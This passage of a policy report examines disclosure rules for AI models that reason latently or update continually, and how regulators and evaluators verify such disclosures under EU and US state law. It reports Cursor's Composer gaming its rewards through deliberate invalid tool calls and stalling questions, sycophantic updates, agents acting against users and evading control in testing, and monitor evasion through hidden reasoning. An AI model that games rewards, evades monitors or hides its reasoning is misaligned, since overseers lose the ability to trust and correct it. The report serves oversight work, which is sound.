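The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The Tab model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If Cursor changed the two rewards to 0.9 and −0.1, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent and users would see many more suggestions, even though the data source was the same. A report on continual learning should therefore describe what the training rewards as well as where the data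 comes from.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor had extended the method to Composer, a model for larger programming tasks. They report that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs its own tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. In a comparison between versions, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13 per cent.

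Composer also learned two ways of avoiding penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid call to a software tool, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases. Both faults arose during live training, so tests of the original release could not have revealed them.

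Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users really want, cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when a model fails to do its job. The GPT-4o update shows how that condition can fail. Users in the trial liked the updated model, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. Programmers can often tell whether code works, but someone asking for personal advice may welcome a bad answer.

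Each version of Composer is still a fixed model that Cursor tests before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers a design in which every acceptance, rejection or correction can change the weights. Such a system has no natural version boundary, so declaring a new version after a million interactions would be as arbitrary as declaring one after ten million. In January 2026, the initiative thought that continual learning at scale was still fairly far off for frontier models.

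### Testing a model that changes every day

Suppose an outside evaluator receives a model on release day and tests it for two weeks. If the developer updates the weights daily, fourteen newer versions will have gone live by the time the evaluator finishes.

| Time between updates | Newer versions live after a two-week evaluation |
|---|---|
| Three months | 0 |
| One day | 14 |
| Five hours | 67 |
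| Two hours | 168 |

If each evaluation takes two weeks and the model updates daily, an evaluator that tests one version at a time would cover only one update in fourteen. To cover all of them, it would need to run fourteen evaluations at once, and every result would still describe a version that was two weeks old. If 1,000 customers each had a model with separate weights that changed every day, 14,000 newer versions would go live during a single evaluation.

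The developer could hold back each update until the evaluator finished, but this would undermine the training method for a system like Cursor's. Jain explains that the mathematics requires data from the model being trained, and data collected before an update comes from a different model. If Cursor released one live version every two weeks, Composer would get 26 rounds of fresh feedback a year instead of as many as 1,752.

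A less demanding arrangement would be to run a short set of automated tests before every update and a full evaluation at regular intervals. The developer would then have to report which tests belong to which set, because "we test every update" could otherwise mean only that the developer checked whether the model still writes working code.

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that full testing after every update is infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. They propose that evaluators run many copies of a system through long simulated histories, some ordinary and some hostile, and pause the learning at intervals to measure each copy's abilities and tendencies. The evaluators would then use the results to train a second system that forecasts how a deployed copy will change.

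Pacchiardi and colleagues also explain why this might fail. Small differences between two copies could grow until the copies behaved very differently. A system might also settle into any of several lasting patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might reach only the harmless ones. Simulations can therefore prove that a harmful pattern exists but can't rule one out, however many runs are harmless. To limit the risk, they suggest systems that stop accumulating experience once forecasts become unreliable, and controls that pause or reverse learning. The paper proposes a research programme and doesn't test it. A developer that adopted the approach could still report how many simulated histories it ran, how long they were, and how far ahead its forecasts had proved accurate.

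### Facts and units for a report on updates

OpenAI and Cursor have already published some of what a report on updates would contain.

| Fact | Suggested unit | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Composer, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | Typical and shortest time between live versions | Five major updates in about a year | As often as every five hours |
| Data source | Types of data and amount per update | Included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Billions of tokens from user interactions |
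| Sets of weights in use | Number at one time, and who receives which | Two for part of the rollback | Number not given; company exploring versions for single organisations |
| Tests rerun | Name of each test, and whether a bad result blocks release | Ability, safety and hands-on tests; none for sycophancy | Company's own tests, including CursorBench |
| Time to reverse | Hours from decision to completion | About 24 | Not given |

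A single update frequency may not be enough to describe future designs. IBM describes Hope, a Google prototype whose parts learn at different speeds. Some adjust to the immediate context, others change more slowly, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. The developer of such a system would have to report a frequency for each part.

The list of tests should show which ones can stop a release. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI treated poor results on its safety tests, which mostly concerned harm by malicious users, as grounds for blocking a launch. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. A list of test names alone would have made the two groups look equally important.

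Developers also need to define carefully what they count as the time to reverse an update. Restoring old weights doesn't remove notes that the faulty version saved to memory, and the restored version may read them. The fault may also have spread to later versions if each one learns from data that the previous one generated. If Cursor found a problem that had entered Composer three days earlier, up to fourteen later versions could have inherited it. The developer should therefore report how far back it can go as well as how quickly. At one version every five hours, storing every version of a model with 500 billion weights for a year would take about 1.75 petabytes, at two bytes per weight. A company might reasonably keep every version for a month or two and only occasional ones after that.

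### What size of change should trigger a report?

A disclosure rule has to distinguish between changes that a developer can just log and changes that it has to report promptly. If every weight change required a separate report, a developer that updated its model every five hours would file up to 1,752 reports a year, and few people would read them. If only named releases required a report, the sycophantic GPT-4o update would not have required one.

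The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would require a model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested and would trigger a new evaluation if it moved further. Distance between weights can be calculated exactly, but it would be a bad choice of measure. An engineer can reorder the units within a layer, along with their connections, and change a large share of the stored numbers without affecting any of the model's answers. A much smaller adjustment could weaken the model's refusals.

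Changes in behaviour are more relevant, but the rule has to compare each version with the last one that evaluators fully tested. The Oxford initiative describes how people who object to a refusal often have legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from satisfied users may gradually refuse less. Suppose a model refuses 98 per cent of a set of harmful requests when evaluators test it, and each daily update lowers that rate by 0.2 percentage points. After 90 days, the rate is 80 per cent. If developers had to report a one-point drop, they would have to do so on the fifth day under this rule, but never if each version were compared only with the previous one.

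Comparing a model with its last evaluated version also makes changes easier to measure. If testers drew a new random sample of requests for each version, they would need about 40,000 requests per version for a fall from 98 to 97.8 per cent to exceed the usual 95 per cent margin of error, but only about 1,900 for a fall from 98 to 97 per cent. A very low threshold would therefore produce many false alarms or require very large tests.

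Reporting triggers based on behaviour work only if someone measures that behaviour, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy in April 2025. Most of the scores it did have looked good, so no threshold on them would have reliably exposed the problem. A rule requiring a report whenever a developer adds a new source of reward could have caught the update. The developer knows about such a change before training starts, and nobody has to guess which behaviour it will affect.

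The same approach suits other changes in how a system learns. A developer would report promptly if it began storing memories as numbers, let agents share memories, started training on live conversations or gave customers separate weights. Some reports would cover harmless changes, but all four kinds of change should be rare enough that writing a short notice for each would take little work.

Developers could keep a log of routine updates for evaluators and regulators, with a summary every month or quarter. Each entry would need a version number, the times that version went live and was withdrawn, the data and rewards used to train it, and its test results. If the system also attached the version number to every answer, an investigator could match a harmful reply to the exact weights that produced it. A developer that rolls back an update for safety reasons should report it separately and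 immediately, regardless of test scores, because it has already decided that the change was serious.

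## What do present laws already require?

OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it had to describe Astra's architecture to the EU's AI Office and explain how it differs from OpenAI's earlier models. American officials are entitled to less information. Only one of three state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53, is in force in December 2026. It lets a developer release a model without reporting whether any layers repeat, where the system stores memories or how often the weights change.

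The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. These companies must keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that following the voluntary code is an adequate way to show compliance.

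*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) contains a Model Documentation Form. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must send the AI Office a Model Report for each of these models.

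The relevant American laws are the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. In California and New York, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of the demanding duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

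| Text | Move to latent reasoning | Memory stored as internal numbers | Weights that change after release | Who sees the report, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1), using the documentation form | In outline ("Model architecture", "Design specifications") | Not named; may belong under "Design specifications" | If the change alters an answer on the form (Measure 1.1) | AI Office and national authorities, on request; companies that build on the model see part of it |
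| EU code, safety chapter | Yes, in general terms (Measures 7.1 and 7.5) | Probably, on request (Measure 10.1) | If the change undermines the company's case for release; otherwise usually every six months for its top models (Measure 7.6) | AI Office, normally by the release date |
| California SB 53 | No (section 22757.12(c)) | No (same section) | A new report only if the model is "substantially modified" (same section) | The public, by the release date |
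| New York RAISE Act | No (section 1421(3)) | No (same section) | As in California (same section) | The public, by the release date |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently not (transparency report) | Apparently not (transparency report) | As in California (transparency report) | The public, before release |

### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained the power a year later to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. That was about a month before Astra came out. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

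SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, but the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect on the same day, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that some of its duties, including audits, begin only in 2028.

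The code of practice applies only to companies that have signed it. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not on the list. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it must produce Model Reports but meet the Act's transparency duties another way. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate.

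### Twenty words on architecture

The Model Documentation Form is the closest thing in present law to a standard form for reporting design facts. Developers enter a general description of the model's architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words. Oliver and Bommasani give "a transformer architecture" as an example. That entry could describe nearly all frontier models, including one that ran its layers 40 times for every token. A more helpful description, such as "a 60-layer transformer in which 20 layers run four times per token", takes only 12 words.

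Other boxes on the form allow longer answers. The recommended lengths are 100 words on the model's main design specifications, 400 on the stages of training (including what the model is "designed to optimise for") and 200 on the reasons for the main training choices. A developer could use the training box to report whether any grader read the chain of thought, but it could also fill in all these boxes without mentioning graders, loops or memory. However, it has to give the AI Office the total number of weights to at least two significant figures.

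The form might still reveal a looped model. Developers have to report a benchmarked amount of computation for inference (running the finished model). In an ordinary transformer, the computation for each token rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The invented model, with 20 of its 60 layers running four times, has the weights of 60 layers but does the computation of 120, about twice what its size suggests. An engineer at the AI Office who compared the two figures might well ask why. The comparison would work less well for a mixture-of-experts model, whose low computation per token could mask the loops.

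The questions about data also lack detail. A developer ticks one box if it trained on user data and another if it trained on synthetic data, which includes text written by other models. These answers don't show whether the developer is still training on conversations after release, or whether the synthetic text included chains of thought. The chains of thought matter if obscured reasoning can pass from one model to the next.

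Developers complete the form and keep it on file. The AI Office must request particular items, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model receive their part of the form, which includes the line on architecture, without asking. They can also request further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer. The developer must revise the form when the facts change and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release, so an investigator could later see what the developer had recorded about each version.

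The Commission can change what this documentation must contain without proposing a new law. Article 53 lets it amend Annexes XI and XII, the lists on which the form is based, "in light of evolving technological developments". It would do so through a delegated act, a rule adopted under powers the legislation has already given it. It could add opaque serial depth, the format in which a system stores memories, or the time between weight updates. This looks like the shortest route in these texts to binding disclosure of design facts.

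### What goes into a Model Report

A Model Report contains more about design, and the developer must send it without being asked. Measure 7.1 calls for a high-level description of the architecture, the training method and the data, and of how each differs from those of the developer's other models on the market. For Astra, this should include the comparison with Sol that outsiders lacked in September. Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office can also request a detailed description of the architecture, and could use this power to ask for the number of layers and passes.

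Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the overall risks from advanced AI. Samwald and colleagues' examples include new architectures that materially improve on the state of the art in efficiency or capability, and a chain of thought that is "less legible by humans". This is the only clause in the texts that comes close to naming the subject of the Astra dispute.

The wording leaves gaps. A developer could argue that its looped design was not novel because a rival had already built one, or that the design did not materially improve anything. A short chain of thought, like many of Astra's, can also be legible yet omit information a monitor needs. But legibility is only one example within a broader category that covers any information relevant to judging whether safeguards work. If a developer counts a chain-of-thought monitor among its safeguards, evidence that the monitor now catches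 less clearly falls within that category.

Signatories must also explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This partly addresses Taylor's worry that safety arguments could expire without anyone noticing. For example, a developer that relied on readable reasoning might write that its argument would fail if monitors caught less than a certain share of sabotage attempts. If that happened, it would have to update the report. However, the developer chooses the conditions and could choose vague ones.

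Each report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. TNW observes that when a model's reasoning is no longer written as text, outsiders can examine only its inputs and outputs. Five samples can show an official what a test looks like, but they are likely to miss anything uncommon. If a model wrote no reasoning in one attempt out of ten, five samples would have only a 41 per cent chance of including such an attempt, and the official would need 29 samples for a 95 per cent chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, though it would need some reason to suspect a problem.

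The same chapter gives outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to its chains of thought "if available". A model that reasoned entirely in internal numbers would produce none. Samwald and colleagues don't name a substitute in that measure, such as access to those numbers, so evaluators could lose a source of evidence just when a new design made them need it.

No clause deals specifically with memory. The safety chapter is about models, and memory often depends on software around the model. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge, however, that this software affects the risks. If the AI Office asks, a signatory must describe in detail how the model fits into larger systems and how those systems' components "build or feed into each other". That should cover a store of internal numbers that agents write and read. But the AI Office would have to know enough to ask, and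 nobody has to tell it how long the numbers are kept or whether anyone can regenerate them from text.

A developer normally has to deliver the full report by the day it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 more business days, but must immediately send an interim report with its case for release and the Measure 7.5 information. The interim report must therefore disclose any loss of legibility in the chain of thought, but a basic description of the architecture can be left for the full report.

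In each report, the developer must also describe in general terms the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, and how future versions may differ. If a company already planned to let a model learn from live conversations, or to replace written reasoning with internal numbers, the AI Office could learn of the change beforehand.

### What the American reports leave out

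Every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report contains the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, its types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A company could build a model on the Coconut design, with no written reasoning, and cover all seven points truthfully without disclosing how the model reasons.

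Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of third-party evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a model evading its developer's control, so an assessment could well discuss how far the developer can monitor the model's reasoning, though the company decides whether to include this. A system card that contains these items satisfies the whole duty, and OpenAI's card for Astra contained far more than the duty requires.

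One reason the California Legislature gave for the law was that voluntary reports were not consistent enough, and it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law made reports mandatory but did little to standardise them, because developers choose their own risk thresholds and decide how to summarise the results. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practices.

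Large developers also have to publish the safety framework itself. New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California asks how it "approaches" them. In both states, the subjects include the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. A developer that manages this risk by reading chains of thought would find it hard to describe its methods without saying so, but it could still leave out what makes the chains readable.

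Officials might also learn from incident reports that monitoring has failed. A developer must report when a model deceives it to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Both deadlines depend on the developer noticing the incident, so if a new architecture made deception harder to see, the number of reports could fall while deception became more common.

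### When a changed model counts as a new one

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer must publish a new transparency report before releasing a "substantially modified" version of a model. The definitions in the California and New York laws don't cover this phrase, so each large developer must state in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. One developer might go by the amount of extra training and another by a rise in scores on dangerous tasks, so the same update could require a report from one and not the other. The new office that will administer New York's law can make rules, and might set a common test.

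An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would probably not count as substantial. The frameworks are about catastrophic risk, so a company has little reason to include a change in how warmly a model agrees with people. A developer that released a new version every five hours could also decide that no single update was substantial, even if the updates added up to a very different model.

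Weight updates count towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that defines a frontier model, because the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 10²⁴ operations a week to train it further on user interactions. After 20 weeks the total is exactly 10²⁶, and in the following week the model legally becomes a frontier model, even though the company has released nothing under a new name.

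The test for European signatories is broader. They must update a Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for release. Examples include a material change in the model's abilities or tendencies through further training, new tools or an "increase in inference compute". The last example is directly relevant to Greenblatt's question about a dial. If OpenAI raised the number of passes through looped layers after release, and this made the model much more capable, the company would have to update the report even though the weights had not changed.

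When a deliberate change triggers an update, the developer must finish the new report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. An engineering team that runs a training round and ships the result has plainly made a deliberate change. It is less clear whether a change is deliberate when any user's correction can alter the weights, because the developer chose the method but not the particular change. A developer that wanted to avoid repeated assessments could argue that such changes aren't deliberate, and the AI Office would have to respond.

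Even if nothing else requires an update, a developer must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their abilities, tendencies and means of acting are unchanged since the last report, a better model is less than a month away, or the developer can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed. The first exception sensibly compares the model with the last version reported to the AI Office, so small changes still count as they add up. But six months is a long time for a system that learns daily. In the earlier example of a model that gradually refuses fewer harmful requests, the refusal rate would fall from 98 to below 62 per cent in six months. Under the broader test, the developer should have reported the change long before then, provided it was measuring refusals.

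Who has to report on a customer's version of a model can depend on who fine-tuned it. Oliver and Bommasani explain that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become the legal provider of the modified version. It then needs to document only the modification, and the original developer's form covers the rest. If the original developer fine-tunes the model itself, its Model Report must describe the versions in use and how their risks and safeguards differ. A developer with 1,000 sets of customer weights would presumably describe them in groups, and nothing requires it to say how many there are.

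### Models that only employees use

California's transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available to others. Before then, the only regular report is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Large developers send this summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York requires the same, but developers need the state office's agreement to use a different schedule. In Illinois, the summaries go to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

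Quarterly summaries can reach officials too late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a company began using a similar model the day after sending a quarterly summary and released it six weeks later, the next summary would still be about seven weeks away, so officials would learn about the internal use only after the public had the model.

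The summaries also cover the company's assessment of risk and need not describe the model, so a company could assess a looped prototype and an ordinary one in the same terms. Maheshwari and colleagues propose one format that would suit California, New York and the EU, with a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. These reports would cover a prototype sooner, but they would not include the depth figures that Redwood Research wants.

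In the EU, a signatory's Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report isn't due until the model goes on the market, so the six-month outlook in an earlier model's report may be the AI Office's best chance to learn about a new architecture while it is still internal.

### What developers may redact

In California and New York, a developer may remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a developer might write in a risk assessment that a new architecture makes monitoring less effective. It could then publish the finding that monitoring is less effective, remove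 the reason, and note that it had withheld a description of the architecture as a trade secret. Readers would still learn that the architecture was relevant to the risk.

The internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from both states' public records laws. New York's office may share them with other parts of government.

European developers have much less freedom to withhold information from the regulator. They must send the AI Office unredacted Model Reports, except where national security law requires redactions. The AI Office and national authorities must protect trade secrets. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary must include the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but it need not describe the architecture.

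The European and American systems therefore fail in different ways. In September 2026, the AI Office was entitled to a description of Astra that might have settled part of the public argument, but had no duty to publish it. Californian officials had little information, at least about the model's design, beyond what was in the system card. The EU has come closest to the confidential reporting to governments that Kolt and colleagues proposed.

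### False statements, broken promises and audits

California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. Neither rule covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A false claim about depth alone would probably fall outside this rule. Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth concerns the design, and a prosecutor would first have to show that it was also a statement about managing catastrophic risk. A developer would face more legal risk if it claimed to prevent sabotage by reading the model's reasoning while knowing that the model no longer wrote most of it down. Because the rule penalizes misleading statements, a company that has never mentioned its model's reasoning architecture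 faces less risk than one that has described it misleadingly.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, which gives the law more force than the short list of required contents for a transparency report would alone. If a company's framework included Redwood Research's recommended policy on latent reasoning as a way of managing catastrophic risk, California's attorney general could sue the company for breaking that policy. The company could change the policy first, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. That would still disclose to outsiders that the company had withdrawn its promise.

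The penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Latham & Watkins put the Illinois maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A frontier developer could easily gain more than these amounts by keeping an efficient design secret, so the laws probably depend more on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit than on the fine.

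Officials may also hear from employees. California protects staff who report to the attorney general or federal authorities a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These protections cover only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may not cover an engineer who designs looped layers, although the state's general whistleblower law could.

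Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also sets rules for the auditors' access to information and the publication of their results. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the auditors' task as assessing compliance with the act, so they might not measure a model's depth. But if a company's framework promised to keep reasoning readable, an auditor would have good reason to ask whether the company had done so.

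### A possible federal standard

Congress could replace much of this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework that would have Congress override state AI laws. Later that month, a bipartisan group introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094). The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to set disclosure requirements for the largest models, working with the Commerce Department and federal science and standards bodies (Bloomberg Government, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026).

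The FTC would decide much of what developers had to report, so the bill could lead to disclosure of loops, memory and weight updates. Its lead co-sponsor, Representative Don Beyer, seemed to want a narrower rule. He said that Congress didn't want companies "giving away their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math", but that the public could have some insight into how they train and test their models. Under such a rule, a developer might have to report whether graders read the chain of thought, which is part of training, but the number of passes through each layer could remain secret as part of the algorithm. A ratio such as "three times the depth of Gemma 3 27B" would be a borderline case.

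The industry group TechNet supported federal transparency rules in general. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thought companies might welcome a single standard but not trust the agency to write it. Joshua Levine, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, objected that the bill seemed more likely to produce lawsuits than transparency. His concern is understandable given the disputes over copyrighted training data, but it applies less to a count of layers or a log of weight updates. These would give copyright holders little to sue over unless the log also named the training data.

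## How can outsiders check what a developer reports?

The AI Office can ask a developer how many layers its model has, but must then decide whether to believe the answer. The available checks range from a signature, which takes almost no effort, to inspectors who work inside the company for months. Each check can confirm some design facts but not others, so the most demanding one isn't always the best. In the arrangements tried so far, developers have kept considerable control over what outsiders see.

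### Signed statements

An executive could sign a specific claim, such as "no layer in this model runs more than four times per token", and face a penalty if it were false. Although the signature isn't evidence about the model, the penalty gives the executive a strong reason to ask the engineers before signing, and a prosecutor can compare the precise claim with the facts. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 would make a poor signed statement because outsiders can't check it.

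How well a penalty deters false statements depends on its size and the chance of getting caught. If a false statement has a one in ten chance of being discovered, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million becomes an expected fine of $100,000, which is trivial for a large developer. Signed statements therefore need a second method that makes discovery more likely. They also don't catch honest mistakes. Before Anthropic discovered its technical errors, an employee could have signed a statement in good faith that no grader read the chain of thought.

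A California court may soon consider how precise a safety statement has to be before it can count as false. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and no court has ruled on the claims. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be far more than the penalties.

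Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Other companies may decide it is safer to write less down. A rule that relies on signed statements would have to make withholding such information at least as risky for a company as disclosing it.

### Interviews and a protected channel for staff

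Redwood Research suggests that an evaluator could verify a company's figures for opaque serial depth without seeing the architecture. It argues that interviews with employees could be enough if employees also had a way to blow the whistle to the evaluator.

An evaluator might interview five engineers separately and ask each how the company calculated a reported figure, which models the figure covered, and whether the company had left out any prototypes. The evaluator could then check whether the answers agreed, without obtaining a diagram of the model. The interviews would take a few days of staff time. They can also reveal things that no document mentions, such as a prototype that half the research team has started using.

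The method fails if the engineers don't know the answer, if the company chooses only those who will give a convenient one, or if they are afraid to speak. Suppose 30 engineers know that a published figure is false, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 79 per cent. If fear cuts each engineer's chance to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 26 per cent. Secrecy also reduces the overall chance, which is 23 per cent if only five people know the true figure and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the falsehood.

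Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak were the first two names on the 2025 position paper on monitorability. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

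OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter.

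Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, an engineer at OpenAI now knows that contact with an evaluator can be followed by dismissal, and can't tell from the public record what contact is allowed. A disclosure rule could list in advance the facts that staff may discuss with an evaluator, such as the number of passes or the inputs to a grader. It would also need to protect those conversations by law, because California's protections cover reports to the attorney general and federal authorities but not to evaluators such as METR.

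### Inspection on the developer's premises

An inspector who can read the code can check a model's structure without relying on anyone's memory, because the settings for a training run normally include the number of layers and any instruction to repeat them. The inspector would still have to confirm that those settings belong to the model in use. One way is to pick a released model, trace it through the company's records to the run that produced it, and check that the number of stored weights matches those settings.

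The inspector could use the same visit to determine whether a grader read the chain of thought. They could look at a random sample of the grader's inputs, then run Redwood Research's check, which reruns the grader with an altered chain of thought. They could also open the agents' stored memory to see whether it contains sentences or numbers.

Inspection can fail because the code is enormous and keeps changing, so a reading that was correct in March may be wrong by May. It also alarms developers more than any other human check. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes their fear that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having a lab's own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring embedded evaluators from working at two labs at once. Barring work at two labs seems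 a reasonable condition of access, but having employees watch could easily discourage staff from speaking freely.

### Tests by outside evaluators

A third-party evaluator can test a model directly instead of relying on the developer's scores. Redwood Research has sketched how such tests of monitorability might work. The tester gives a model an ordinary task together with a forbidden one and measures how often a monitor catches the model attempting the forbidden task. The tester starts with a simple instruction, then tries better instructions, then trains the model a little in case it has been underperforming on purpose. Redwood also wants evaluators to study real misbehaviour the developer has found and check how much of the decision to misbehave appears in the model's written reasoning.

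METR has the longest public record of this kind of outside review. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, METR (2025) received an unredacted copy, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key staff. When it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) also compared the published version with the original and assessed Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions. This check takes little effort and is useful because readers of a redacted report otherwise cannot tell whether the missing text matters.

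METR has examined developers' models and systems as well as their documents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI in the autumn. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

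Tests like these show that outsiders find problems a company has missed. They are a poor way to confirm how a model is designed, because a score doesn't show what produced it. But testing could settle Greenblatt's question about the dial if the developer let the evaluator vary the number of passes.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case of outside access is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation covered. It excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The three investigators could not run the internal model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They also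 could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for data.

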